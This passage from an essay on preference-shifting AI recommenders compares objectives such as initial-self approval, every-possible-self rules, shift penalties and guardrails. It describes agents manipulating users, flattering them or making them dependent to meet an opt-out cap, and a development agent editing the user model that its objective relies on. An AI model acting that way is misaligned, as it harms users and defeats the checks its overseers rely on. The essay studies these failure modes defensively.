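| Reward at each moment, without altering how preferences would naturally change | The agent may be able to do little or nothing |
| Only the next reward | Clickbait can still pay |
| Reward as judged by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
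| Outcomes that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging an agent by the user's initial views avoids the agent's influence, but it can still harm the user. A therapy chatbot that served those views would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought if the user endorsed them at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that systems tied closely to a society's past preferences become less aligned as people and their circumstances change. Periodically asking people again doesn't necessarily help, because someone whom the agent has kept in their old views may ask it to continue.

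Relying on the initial self doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to dislike it.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious. A policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

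where θ is one set of preferences the person could come to have, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by those preferences. Bob's original self objects to every conspiracy theory, so the agent has to leave him alone. That seems right, but the same numbers could describe a fitness app that nags a reluctant person until they enjoy exercise. The formula would forbid this too, although many people would welcome it. The mathematics can't separate the two cases, so somebody has to judge which influence is legitimate.

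A weaker rule would require approval from only two selves, the one before the change and the one after it. Manipulation alone couldn't satisfy this rule, because the earlier self judges the plan before the agent has had any influence. The rule would allow a language course that a person wants now and is glad of later, but it would block therapy that a person resists at first and later values.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should govern how preferences develop over time instead of satisfying them at one moment. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. This suggests judging a new want partly by whether it fits the person's values, which would count against the assistant that talked somebody out of caring about their health. But values also change, and Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking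 about preferences partly creates them. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An agent that controlled a survey's wording could therefore influence the standard by which people judge that agent.

### Which methods can work together

Guardrails can catch some of the harm that changed incentives miss. For example, a path-specific objective may not account for users' growing annoyance, while a cap on opt-outs would catch it. But if the agent is trained to meet that cap, it has a new incentive to influence users, because flattering them or making them dependent also reduces opt-outs. The company could apply the cap only in release tests, but a development agent that kept trying new versions might still find one that passed by making users dependent.

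Safety filters and limits on individual messages combine more easily with the other methods, because they act after the agent has chosen. Short horizons combine less well with shift penalties. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, with a shift penalty, the one-step agent did worse on the combined score than the long-horizon agent, since it couldn't plan for the later effects of its recommendations.

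Any combination of guardrails and incentive changes has to cover the development agent as well. If that agent keeps whichever version earns the most watch time over two weeks, watch time gained by changing users counts again, even if every version trains on a path-specific objective. The company would have to use the path-specific objective to score versions as well as train them, and stop the development agent from editing the user model that the objective relies on.

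Several of these methods assume that designers can say what a person would have been like without the agent. Shift penalties need this to set their natural reference, path-specific objectives need it to set their default, and the rule about every possible self needs it to make its comparison with inaction. The first two also need a model of how people change, and the tests described here used simulated people who changed according to rules the researchers wrote. Short horizons need neither the comparison person nor the model, but they assume that harmful influence takes more than one step and that no outer process selects for it. Human correction assumes that the agent leaves at least some judges uninfluenced.

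A company could replace part of the imagined comparison with a real one by giving a random group of new users a simple feed, such as a chronological one, and measuring how their interests develop. The users should be new so that the usual feed hasn't already changed them. A chronological feed also influences people, so the company would still have to defend it as a fair reference.
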